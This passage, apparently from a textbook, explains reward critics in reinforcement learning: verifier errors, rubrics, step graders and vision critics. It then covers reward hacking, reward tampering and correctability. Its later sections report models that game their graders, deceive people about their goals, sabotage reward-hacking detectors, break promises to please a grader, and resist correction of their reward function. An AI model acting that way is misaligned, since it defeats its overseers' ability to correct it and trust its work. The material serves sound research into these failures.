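A simple way to summarize such a test is to subtract the average reward for wrong answers from the average reward for correct ones. If $\rho^+$ is the share of wrong answers that the critic accepts and $\rho^-$ is the share of correct answers that it rejects, the difference is

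$$J = (1 - \rho^-) - \rho^+$$

The first two rows below come from one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey that used a standard set of mathematics problems. The last two rows are arithmetic.

| Critic | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model as verifier | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| Correct reward, flipped 40% of the time | 40% | 40% | 0.20 |
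| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The theory that Gupta and Joshi review predicts that random errors slow learning in proportion to $J$ as long as $J$ is positive. Some experiments fit this well. One language model reached 72.0% on the mathematics problems when the rewards for 40% of the questions were flipped, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But another model's training collapsed with only 30% flipped. $J$ also treats the two kinds of error alike, but in experiments, accepting wrong answers did more harm than rejecting correct ones.

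Judges often make systematic errors. In one study, judges accepted replies that consisted of only a single symbol or a stock opening phrase. On average, Llama-3-70B wrongly accepted these replies 80.6% of the time, GPT-4o 14.6% and o1 6.0%. These are older models, but larger judges weren't reliably safer than smaller ones. The next section describes what happens when a learner discovers such a weakness.

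A judge's accuracy also depends on who wrote the answers and how hard the questions are. One judge without an answer key correctly rejected 68% of the wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a strong one, whose mistakes were presumably harder to spot. It wrongly rejected 49% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of the questions, but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. So a judge that does well in tests before training may do worse as the learner improves.

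Adding more judges helps less when they tend to make the same mistakes, as nine leading models did. Researchers estimated that together the nine were worth about two independent votes. If their mistakes had been independent, a majority vote would have removed most of them.

### Writing the standard down

A rubric is a list of specific criteria, each worth some number of points, that a judge checks one at a time. Suppose someone asks a medical chatbot about sudden chest pain, and a doctor has written this rubric:

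| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the person to call emergency services now | +6 | met | not met |
| Asks about other symptoms | +2 | not met | met |
| Explains possible causes | +2 | not met | met |
| Recommends waiting to see if it passes | −5 | not met | met |
| Total | | 6 | −1 |

Dividing by the 10 points available gives rewards of 0.6 and −0.1. Answer B is longer and might seem more thorough to a judge without the rubric. With the rubric, the judge only decides whether each statement is true of the answer, and the doctor has already decided how much each one matters. *HealthBench* (Arora and colleagues, 2025) grades medical conversations this way, using criteria written by doctors.

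The judge can still get individual criteria wrong. In one of Gupta and Joshi's studies, a weak judge credited 10.3% of the medical criteria that an answer had not met and missed 6.8% of those it had met. On science rubrics, the rates were 19.8% and 4.4%, respectively. The study compared the judge with a panel of stronger models, not with people, so these figures leave out any mistakes that the panel shared with the judge. In another study, 18 judges scored between 56% and 85% accuracy on the harder half of the disputed criteria, where guessing would give 50%.

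A perfectly accurate judge can't repair a bad rubric. If the doctor forgot to penalize invented drug names, answers that contain them lose no points. After researchers trained a model with a strong judge and a set of rubrics, judges who compared answers without the rubrics preferred the original model's on 78.4% of the requests. The trained model had presumably learned to meet the criteria in ways that made its answers worse. Rubrics written by someone with access to a good reference answer led to a score of 35.9 on *HealthBench*, compared with 32.0 for rubrics written without one.

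### Grading each step

A process reward model grades the steps of an answer as well as, or instead of, its result. It estimates the probability that the latest step is correct, given the question and the reasoning so far. If a four-step solution gets 0.95, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9, the third step is probably wrong, and a designer has to decide how to combine the scores into one for the whole answer. The product is 0.15 and the minimum is 0.2, so either would mark the solution as poor. The sum, 2.95, is a worse choice because it rewards extra steps, as the bonus per step did in the maze. Adding four obvious steps at 0.95 each would raise it to 6.75.

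This type of critic can catch the pupil who crosses out the sixes, but it needs much more detailed labels. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) released PRM800K, about 800,000 human judgments of single steps in mathematical solutions. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20% of these labels are wrong.

To avoid this work, researchers can produce labels automatically by having a model finish the solution several times from each step, as in *VinePPO*. But the grader then learns to predict eventual success, which makes it a value critic. It could give the pupil's mistake a high score, since crossing out the sixes leads to the right answer every time.

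Step graders also respond to style. In one experiment, researchers trained a model with rewards from a step grader. When they reworded the trained model's answers, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared.

### Critics for camera images

A robot that folds shirts needs a critic that can interpret images. One such critic is a success detector, a network that takes a picture or short video of an attempt and outputs whether the robot completed the task. In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (2023), Du and colleagues took Flamingo, a model that reads both images and text, and trained it on people's judgments to answer yes-or-no questions about whether an agent had followed its instructions. The resulting detector beat task-specific detectors when the wording of the instructions or the look of the scene changed. First-person videos of people doing everyday tasks remained difficult.

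Rocamonde and colleagues (2023) did without task-specific training in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*. They used CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, which turns an image into a list of numbers $v$ and a sentence into another list $w$. The lists are similar if the sentence fits the image. The reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

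$$r = \frac{v \cdot w}{\lVert v \rVert\,\lVert w \rVert}$$

A simulated humanoid learned to kneel, do the splits and sit in the lotus position with one sentence per task as its only instruction. The method had trouble with spatial relations and with scenes that didn't look realistic. For example, if a model is bad at telling left from right, the caption "a cup to the left of a plate" fits the mirror image of the scene almost as well as the scene itself.

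The critic and the policy can also learn together. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Internally Rewarded Reinforcement Learning*, describe a humanoid robot that must count objects, such as small blue cubes, on a table where some objects hide others. The robot walks around the table to get a better view. Its reward comes from an object counter that uses the robot's camera images to estimate the probability $q$ of the correct count, so a more informative view gets a higher reward. But at first the counter is untrained, and the robot collects views that are useless for training it.

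A common reward here is the logarithm of $q$, minus a constant. Logarithms magnify small errors when $q$ is low. If the right value is 0.05 and a partly trained counter outputs 0.01, the reward is off by 1.6, but if the counter outputs 0.91 instead of 0.95, the reward is off by only 0.04. Li and colleagues replaced the logarithm with a clipped linear function, and training became faster and more stable. They call their critic a "reward model" to avoid confusion with the value critic of actor–critic methods.

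False positives are a particular problem for robots because a beginner nearly always fails. Suppose a detector recognizes 90% of successes and wrongly accepts 5% of failures. These are the rewards from 1,000 attempts at two stages of training:

| Robot's success rate | Rewarded successes | Rewarded failures | Share of rewards that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | about 50 | 85% |
| 50% | 450 | 25 | 5% |

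The detector is equally accurate in both rows, with a $J$ of 0.85. A success is still 18 times as likely as a failure to earn a reward, so learning can go in the right direction if the false positives are random. But if most of them come from attempts in which the gripper hides the shirt from the camera, the beginner will get most of its rewards for hiding the shirt.

The detector needs many examples of failure to reduce these errors, but people who record robots for training tend to keep the successes. One remedy is to pair a video with the wrong instruction, so that a successful attempt to fold a shirt becomes a failed attempt to hang it up. This won't teach the detector what a nearly folded shirt looks like, though.

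### Random rewards that raised test scores

By the calculation above, a reward based on a coin toss has a $J$ of 0 and should teach nothing. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tried it anyway. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with GRPO and several different rewards. Before training, it solved 49.4% of the problems in MATH-500, a standard test. The gains were:

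| An answer gets 1 if | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| it is correct | 29.1 |
| it matches the model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| it matches a chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| a coin lands heads | 21.4 |
| it contains an answer in a box | 13.8 |

The same rewards helped models from other families much less. Llama, from Meta, and OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, improved little or got worse with random rewards. Qwen's advantage also mostly disappeared on a 2025 competition whose questions were written after the model's training data was collected, where every reward except the one for correctness changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

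GRPO compares each answer with its group, so if most of the rewarded answers happened to be correct, most of the penalized answers were too. The correctness of the rewarded answers therefore doesn't explain the result. The updates must have strengthened something the model could already do.

Shao and colleagues identified one such habit in Qwen, which was writing Python code that it had no way of running. Before training, 65% of its answers contained code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without code. Training with random rewards raised the share with code to as much as 95.6%. If the two accuracies had stayed the same, this change would have added about 10 points, or nearly half the gain. Making the model start each answer with "Let's solve this using Python" added 15 points without any training. The same sentence lowered one Llama model's accuracy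 by 21.6 points.

In the revised version of the paper, Shao and colleagues argue that random rewards favour the habit because GRPO limits each change in probability. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.6 can gain 0.12 in one update, while a token at 0.05 can gain only 0.01, so common habits can gain more. When they removed the limit, the steady improvement disappeared, although performance in individual runs still rose or fell by chance.

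Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, disagree. In their runs the limit affected no more than 0.2% of tokens, and removing it often improved the results. They also got gains from random rewards with two stronger models, one of them a version of Llama trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. They propose that strong models benefit because fewer of their wrong answers are available to be rewarded by accident. If $n$ of a group's $G$ answers are correct, the expected loss of useful signal from random rewards is

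$$\frac{n(G-n)}{G}$$

With 16 answers, the loss is 4 if 8 are correct and 1.75 if either 14 or 2 are correct. The loss measures only how much of the correct reward's signal is missing, so it could explain why random rewards do a strong model little harm, but it is a weak explanation for an improvement.

Another possible explanation is that Qwen's training data included the test problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a newer test, both rates were 0%. Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorized, and only correct rewards reliably improved Qwen's performance on them.

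In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) found that training Qwen with spurious rewards raised the probability it gave to the memorized answers but lowered the probability it gave to the text of the questions. They traced the recall of answers to a few of the model's middle layers, and could strengthen or weaken it by adjusting particular units there. They found no similar pattern in Llama.

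Part of the gain may also come from comparing against a baseline that is too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that training should at least beat a well-chosen prompt, which requires no training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post to the original paper, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen's score on MATH-500 by 19.4% over its default prompt, almost as much as training with coin-toss rewards did.

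Memorization can't be the full story, however. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, used newly generated arithmetic problems and two versions of the same OLMo model. One came from the end of its general training on web text. The other had gone slightly further, into a stage with more carefully selected data. Each version learned from exactly the same answers with exactly the same random rewards, in 16 runs:

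| Answers came from | Version trained | Accuracy before | Average gain | Best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | earlier | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier version | later | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later version | earlier | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later version | later | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The later version gained more even from the earlier version's answers, so the difference must come from the model being trained. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Accuracy in the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, it stayed between 14.5% and 23%.

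The best runs are less surprising than they look because someone picked them by checking their answers against an answer key. Selecting among random changes can improve almost anything, and here the answer key acts as the critic. The average gains don't depend on this selection, but they are much smaller. The large spread between runs may also explain why Wu and colleagues saw only unstable results on fresh arithmetic problems.

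Researchers still disagree about the mechanism, but the results mean that a rise in test scores shows a reward contained useful information only if a random reward doesn't produce the same rise. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model.

### What each critic has to go on

| Critic | Standard | What it reads | Information it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
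| Reward model | what raters preferred | the request and the answer, or a clip | anything the raters didn't notice or check |
| Answer checker | the answer key | the final answer | the reasoning, and correct answers in an unexpected form |
| Unit tests | the chosen test cases | the program's behaviour on those cases | all other cases, and whether people can read the code |
| Judge without a rubric | its instructions and what it learned about good answers | the full text | facts it doesn't know and can't look up |
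| Judge with a rubric | the written criteria | the full text | qualities that nobody listed |
| Step grader | whether each step is correct | the reasoning so far | whether the written steps are how the model got its answer |
| Image critic | a description or examples of success | pixels | anything hidden or outside the frame |

A designer can combine critics that miss different errors. For a program that fixes bugs and explains the fix, tests can grade the code and a judge can grade the explanation. The designer then has to decide how many failed tests a clear explanation can offset, just as the taxi's minutes had to be weighed against its kilowatt-hours.

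Combining critics doesn't help if they all lack the same information. If the delivery robot breaks a vase inside its box, a success detector would still find a box on the doormat, a verifier would find the correct address in the delivery record, and a judge would find nothing wrong with the robot's written report.

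## What goes wrong when the learner can exploit or alter its critic?

Russell and Norvig want the performance standard to be fixed, out of the agent's reach, and based on the state of the world rather than the agent's opinion of how it is doing. *Intelligent Agents* points out that an agent could otherwise get a perfect score by deluding itself. People do this on a small scale when they fail to get something, such as a Nobel Prize, and decide they never wanted it.

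Even a fixed standard can fail if the designer measures the wrong thing. In one example, the designer scores a vacuum cleaner by how much dirt it picks up in an eight-hour shift. The machine can pick up the dirt, dump it back on the floor and pick it up again. With 10 grams of dirt in the room, cleaning once scores 10, but picking up the same dirt eight times scores 80. Researchers call this reward hacking, because the machine gets a high reward without doing what the designer wanted. The machine exploits an error in the critic without changing the critic.

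A machine with access to its own software could instead edit the program that computes the score. It could also hold dust in front of the dirt sensor all day. Both are reward tampering, but the first changes the reward function and the second changes the function's input. A remedy for one may not prevent the other, and neither remedy stops the machine from dumping dirt on the floor.

### Why optimization finds the critic's errors

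A critic can be right about nearly everything and still lead a learner astray. Suppose a language model's answers vary evenly in quality from 0 to 10, and a reward model scores 99% of them exactly right. The other 1% are worthless, but they share a feature that makes the reward model give them an 11. A program samples some answers and keeps the one with the highest score:

| Answers sampled | Chance that the kept answer is worthless | Average score | Average true quality |
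|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5.06 | 4.95 |
| 10 | 10% | 9.27 | 8.22 |
| 100 | 63% | 10.60 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 11.00 | 0.00 |

The reward model is equally accurate in every row. With ten samples, a higher score usually means a better answer. With a thousand, the best honest answers are already close to 10, and only the reward model's error can raise the score further. Reinforcement learning searches in a similar way over many updates, because each update makes high-scoring answers more likely.

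Some errors in a critic are harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that adds the same constant to every score. The scores are all wrong, but they still rank answers correctly, so picking the highest one can't systematically make things worse. An error does damage when it favours something the learner can produce more of. In one case the paper cites, a prompt change raised a program's "rationale alignment" score from 23.1% to 80.0% by mimicking wording, without making the program any more precise at identifying defects.

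### How far a learner can trust its reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human graders, because having people grade every answer would have cost too much. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's judgments, optimized a language model against each smaller one, and tracked both scores. The smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell.

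They measured optimization by the KL divergence $K$, which indicates how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the original policy's. For picking the best of $n$ answers, the usual formula is

$$K = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

so ten samples give about 1.4 and a thousand give about 5.9. With $d = \sqrt{K}$, their fit for the change in gold score was

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ sets how quickly errors offset that improvement. Quality peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. Both coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, but their relation to the amount of comparison data was less clear.

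Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out that relation. They model an answer's true quality as a random draw from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and prove a limit on how much any policy can gain from $M$ comparisons:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given request. Suppose $p$ is 0.01 and $K$ is 4. With 600 comparisons, the logarithm is about 2.6, so the data is the tighter limit and the gain can't exceed 2.3$\sigma$. With 300,000 comparisons, the logarithm is 8.7, so $K$ becomes the limit, at 2.8$\sigma$. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend letting $K$ grow in step with the logarithm of the data. A policy that moves further risks over-optimizing.

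They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. For each amount of data, they recorded the highest gold score that any amount of selection could reach. This peak grew roughly with $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons takes 500 times as much labelling but raises $\sqrt{\ln M}$ by only about 40%. For the smallest reward model, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. A plain logarithm did almost as well, at 99.0%, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than the diminishing benefit of extra data.

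Both studies measure "true" quality by the scores of another model, the gold model. The curves won't show errors in those scores, whether or not people would make the same errors. Aouad and colleagues list tests with human preferences as future work.

Over-optimization can occur even without a separate reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes it in ordinary training on human feedback, in selection among finished answers, and in direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Quality can rise and then fall, but *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) in which it can also improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then improve, depending on the conditions.

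### What else a model learns from reward hacking

The damage may extend beyond the hacked task. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a pretrained model general knowledge about reward hacking, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real coding tasks whose graders the researchers knew were exploitable. Afterwards they tested it in situations unrelated to those tasks.

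Once the model had learned to hack, it also deceived people about its goals and cooperated with malicious users in the other tests, although the training had never rewarded either. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Safety training on ordinary conversations improved its behaviour there, but the model still misbehaved on agentic tasks.

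When the researchers changed a few words in the training prompt to tell the model that exploiting the grader was acceptable in this setting, the model still learned to exploit it, but most of the wider misbehaviour did not appear. So the wider misbehaviour seems to come from what the model learns about itself when it breaks a rule, rather than from the exploit alone. The experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training has this effect, because the researchers gave the model knowledge of the exploits and deliberately chose vulnerable tasks.

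### Rewriting the reward function

An agent that can edit its reward function may have a strong incentive to do so. Suppose an agent has ten steps and earns 1 per step for doing its task as intended, or 10 in total. It could instead spend the first step rewriting the function to give 10 on every later step, whatever it does. It would then earn nothing on the first step and 90 over the other nine.

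The can-collecting robot had a similar option and refused it when it judged the change by its old rule. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) calls this "current-RF optimization" (RF stands for reward function) and traces it to a 2007 design by Jürgen Schmidhuber. The agent predicts the outcome of each plan and scores it with its current reward function. If it expects to stop working after rewriting that function, the plan scores 0, because the current function gives no reward for idleness.

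The score of 0 depends on that expectation. If the agent assumes it would keep working after the rewrite, the plan scores 9, because the rewrite takes up one step. Honest work scores 10, so the agent refuses the rewrite under either assumption. But if the rewrite took no time, an agent that assumed it would keep working would score both plans at 10 and have no reason to prefer either.

Everitt and colleagues show why this matters with a small grid world. An agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area, and its designers want only diamonds there. Its reward function has a setting of +1 or −1 for each type of object, and it wrongly starts out rewarding rocks. A user corrects the settings if the agent walks past. There are also tiles that let the agent flip the settings itself. The best policy depends on how the agent plans:

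| How the agent plans | What it does |
|---|---|
| Maximizes the reward it will actually receive | Sets both objects to +1 and collects everything |
| Uses its present function, and foresees that a new function would change its later choices | Avoids the user and the tiles, and collects rocks |
| Uses its present function, and plans as if the function would never change | Doesn't avoid the user, accepts the correction, and collects diamonds |

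The second agent doesn't tamper with its function, but it protects a wrong function just as firmly as a right one. The third can be corrected, but it doesn't try to protect its function from accidents. These results describe perfect planners rather than trained programs.

The remedy also depends on three assumptions. First, the reward function must affect the world only through the agent's actions. If others can read the function, the agent may want to change it to convince them that it will cooperate. Second, changes to the function must not carry useful information about the world. Otherwise, an agent that foresees the effects of a change might edit its function just to learn from the user's reaction. Third, the function must score states of the world, not the contents of future reward functions. A function that gave a bonus for having a new function would give the agent a reason to replace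 it.

A more basic assumption is that the agent plans by using its present reward function to evaluate imagined futures. A policy trained with PPO or GRPO doesn't have to plan this way. If it accidentally rewrites its reward function and then receives a reward of 90, the update makes the rewrite more likely next time. A designer can try to isolate or encrypt the program that computes the reward, but Everitt and colleagues don't expect such defences to work indefinitely as agents become more capable.

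### Controlling what the critic receives

An agent that judges plans by its current reward function may still have an incentive to tamper with the function's inputs. In one of Everitt and colleagues' examples, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and stops driving. The plan scores highly because the car's unchanged reward function gives a high score for those coordinates.

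In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau imagined a "delusion box" that gives an agent complete control over its own observations. An agent that maximizes a reward computed from those observations can use the box to show itself whatever earns the most reward. They compared agents that sought reward, a goal, accurate predictions or knowledge, and concluded that only the knowledge-seeking agent behaved entirely as expected. That agent has little use for the box because it learns nothing from observations it chose itself.

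Using the box usually makes it harder for the agent to see its surroundings. If the agent and its reward function share a camera, an agent that tapes a picture of diamonds over the lens can no longer see where it is going. But if the reward function has its own camera, the agent can tape the picture over that one and still see.

One remedy is to compute the reward from the whole history, which would include the agent picking up the tape. A function that rewarded only one known good policy would prevent tampering but leave the agent little to learn, as with the blue paint. A useful function must detect unfamiliar forms of tampering, which is much harder.

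To fix this, Bill Hibbard proposed in 2012 that the reward be computed from the agent's beliefs instead of its observations. An agent that has taped a picture of diamonds over its lens should know that it is looking at a picture. If its reward depends on how many diamonds it believes are in the goal area, the tape won't increase that reward.

When reward depends on an agent's beliefs, the difficulty lies in reading those beliefs. Suppose an agent stores its confidence that a diamond is in the goal area as the first of two numbers, so (0.9, 0.1) means the diamond is probably there. If further training reverses the order, (0.9, 0.1) means it is probably missing, and the same reward function now encourages the opposite behaviour. The agent could have a reason to cause such a change unless it plans as if the way it stores beliefs will stay the same. The beliefs also have to include the diamonds,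 and an agent trained to predict its observations will track them only if they affect something it might later observe.

### Do trained systems seek reward?

The worry about tampering assumes that the agent wants reward. Turner disputes this in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task and getting no reward. He argues that reinforcement learning doesn't usually produce such agents, because reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and those need not be about reward.

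Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts trash in a bin. The robot is processing information about trash and bins as it works, so the reward updates strengthen its tendency to find trash and put it away. By the time it is capable enough to understand the button, it chooses plans by whether the trash ends up in the bin, and pressing the button doesn't put any trash there. It can also predict that pressing the button would make it care more about buttons and less about trash, which is a reason not to press it.

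Turner argues that training selects equally for reward and for anything that always accompanies it, so selection for high reward doesn't show that the learner will pursue reward itself. If the only red object in a maze marks the goal, training selects equally for reaching the goal, reaching red objects and getting reward. Similarly, evolution selected for leaving descendants but produced animals that pursue food and sex. Proofs that a learner will find the reward-maximizing policy don't settle the question either, because they typically require the learner to try everything, and a robot that did so would soon destroy itself.

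Turner limits the claim to methods such as PPO, and accepts that an agent programmed to search for the plan with the most reward would seek reward. He also grants that a robot that happened to press the button early in training would become more likely to press it again. He advises keeping the button out of the robot's reach until the robot can predict what pressing it would do.

In the discussion below the essay, Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on learning from comparisons, answered that incomplete exploration shouldn't be enough to produce an agent that cares about the task instead of the reward, unless the two match perfectly in practice. Steven Byrnes replied that they might only have to match closely in the first few examples. The agent could come to want the task done, and if it was clever enough by then, it might avoid experiences that would change what it wants. Lukas Finnveden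 pointed out that this is less plausible when small mismatches occur all the time. An AI trained on human feedback can almost always do slightly better by working out which answer the human will rate highest.

Their disagreement therefore depends partly on how accurate the critic is. If the person with the button can see the whole room, a robot that cares about trash and one that cares about the button earn the same reward. If the person can't see behind the sofa, the second robot can push trash there and earn 12 an hour against the first robot's 10, so updates will tend to favour it. Real critics often make mistakes like this, so Turner's argument is weakest where the critic is poor and the learner can model it.

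*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a language model follows its developers' wishes or its grader. Both kinds of model behave identically as long as the developers and the grader agree. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and memos, in which the two disagree. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed.

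The method describes two opposed preferences, so a copy of the model has to side with one. Describing only the grader's preference wouldn't have worked, because a model might assume that its users want the same thing. The researchers first checked the method on models they had trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom the model had been trained to please each time.

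They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from two points in its reinforcement learning, neither of which had received safety training. In one task, the model promises its supervisor to be honest and can finish the work only by breaking the promise:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
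| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version mostly did what it believed the grader rewarded, regardless of which option the leadership preferred. Across 14 coding tests of harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, the preference for the grader also tended to grow during training. Preferences between other parties, such as users and the leadership, changed comparatively little. Training an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to exploit graders raised its average shift toward the grader from 33 to 86 points.

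These results count against the view that reward only shapes habits and never becomes something the model tracks. They don't fully refute Turner, because his test is whether an agent would take reward without doing any task, and here finishing the task earned the reward. Højmark and colleagues also count a model as reward-seeking if it pleases the grader for some further purpose, such as avoiding modification. Their results cover only coding environments, and they can't rule out that some unnoticed feature of the documents favoured the grader. The trend during training comes from versions of o3 without safety training, so it may not hold for models that have had it.

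Evidence also comes from other developers' models. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing an internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward, so the model apparently used that representation to earn reward. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in an OpenAI evaluation seemed to act mainly to understand how the scorer worked.

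### How to score a model that cheats

Reward hacking also makes it harder to measure what a model can do. METR estimates a model's "time horizon," the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR's estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 11.3 hours, about 71 hours and over 270 hours, depending on how it scored the attempts in which the model cheated. METR didn't consider these figures robust.

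Suppose a model makes 100 attempts at tasks of a certain length, succeeding honestly in 40, failing honestly in 30 and cheating in 30. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the testers leave those attempts out, and 70% if cheating counts as success. Tasks of this length are beyond the model's horizon under the first rule and within it under the other two. The right rule depends on whether the testers want to know what the model will do honestly or what it can get past a grader, so they can't choose it from the recordings of the attempts.

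### Keeping the standard correctable

Russell and Norvig's requirement seems to leave designers in a difficult position. The agent in the grid world will collect rocks forever unless someone can change the standard, but if the designers can change it, the agent may be able to influence what they change it to. In *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) look for a way to let the reward function improve without letting the learner steer it.

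Armstrong and colleagues' main example is a child who will become either a banker or a doctor, and who adopts whichever goal a parent recommends. The banker's goal is easy to satisfy and earns a reward of 10, while the doctor's earns 1. If the child knows that its mother would say "banker" and its father "doctor," it does best by asking its mother, and so chooses its own goal by choosing whom to ask. They call such a learning process riggable.

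If the parents always agree, asking either one only reveals what both of them think. The process is then uninfluenceable, which means that the reward function depends on facts about the world and not on what the learner does. Let $h$ be everything the agent has done and observed, $\mu$ a possible world and $R$ a reward function. The process is uninfluenceable if we can write

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h)$$

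The first factor specifies which reward function is right in each possible world, and it doesn't depend on the agent's actions. Those actions can change only the second factor, the agent's belief about which world it is in. So the agent can't change the standard, even though its estimate of the standard keeps changing.

A weaker condition is that no action changes the agent's reward function on average. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process that meets this condition unriggable, and show that the condition isn't enough. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays White or Black, and the program is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can choose to be rewarded if its opponent wins instead. Either way, there is a 50% chance that it will be rewarded for a White win, so the average reward function doesn't change. But losing on purpose is much easier than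 winning, so the program should make the swap.

An agent with an uninfluenceable process has a reason to seek correction, because a correction is information about what the designers want. In the grid world, Everitt and colleagues find that such an agent visits the user as soon as possible if it knows the user's corrections are reliable. It might also gather information in ways nobody wants, such as interrogating the user. And it may ignore a correct instruction if the designers gave it a wrong model of how their instructions relate to their wishes. The agent can't learn the right model from data, because it never observes the true reward function.

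Another approach doesn't need that model. The agent maximizes the reward function it would have ended up with if it had followed some fixed, safe policy. Similarly, a child who must follow the advice its father would have given gains nothing by asking its mother. But the agent may ignore a real correction if its designers would not have made that correction under the safe policy.

Everitt and colleagues therefore suggest combining uninfluenceable learning with the third planner from the grid world. The agent learns what the designers want, but plans as if its way of learning will never change, so it has no reason to prevent them from changing it. If the learning starts going wrong, the designers can replace it with a process that always returns the current reward function, and then correct that function by hand.
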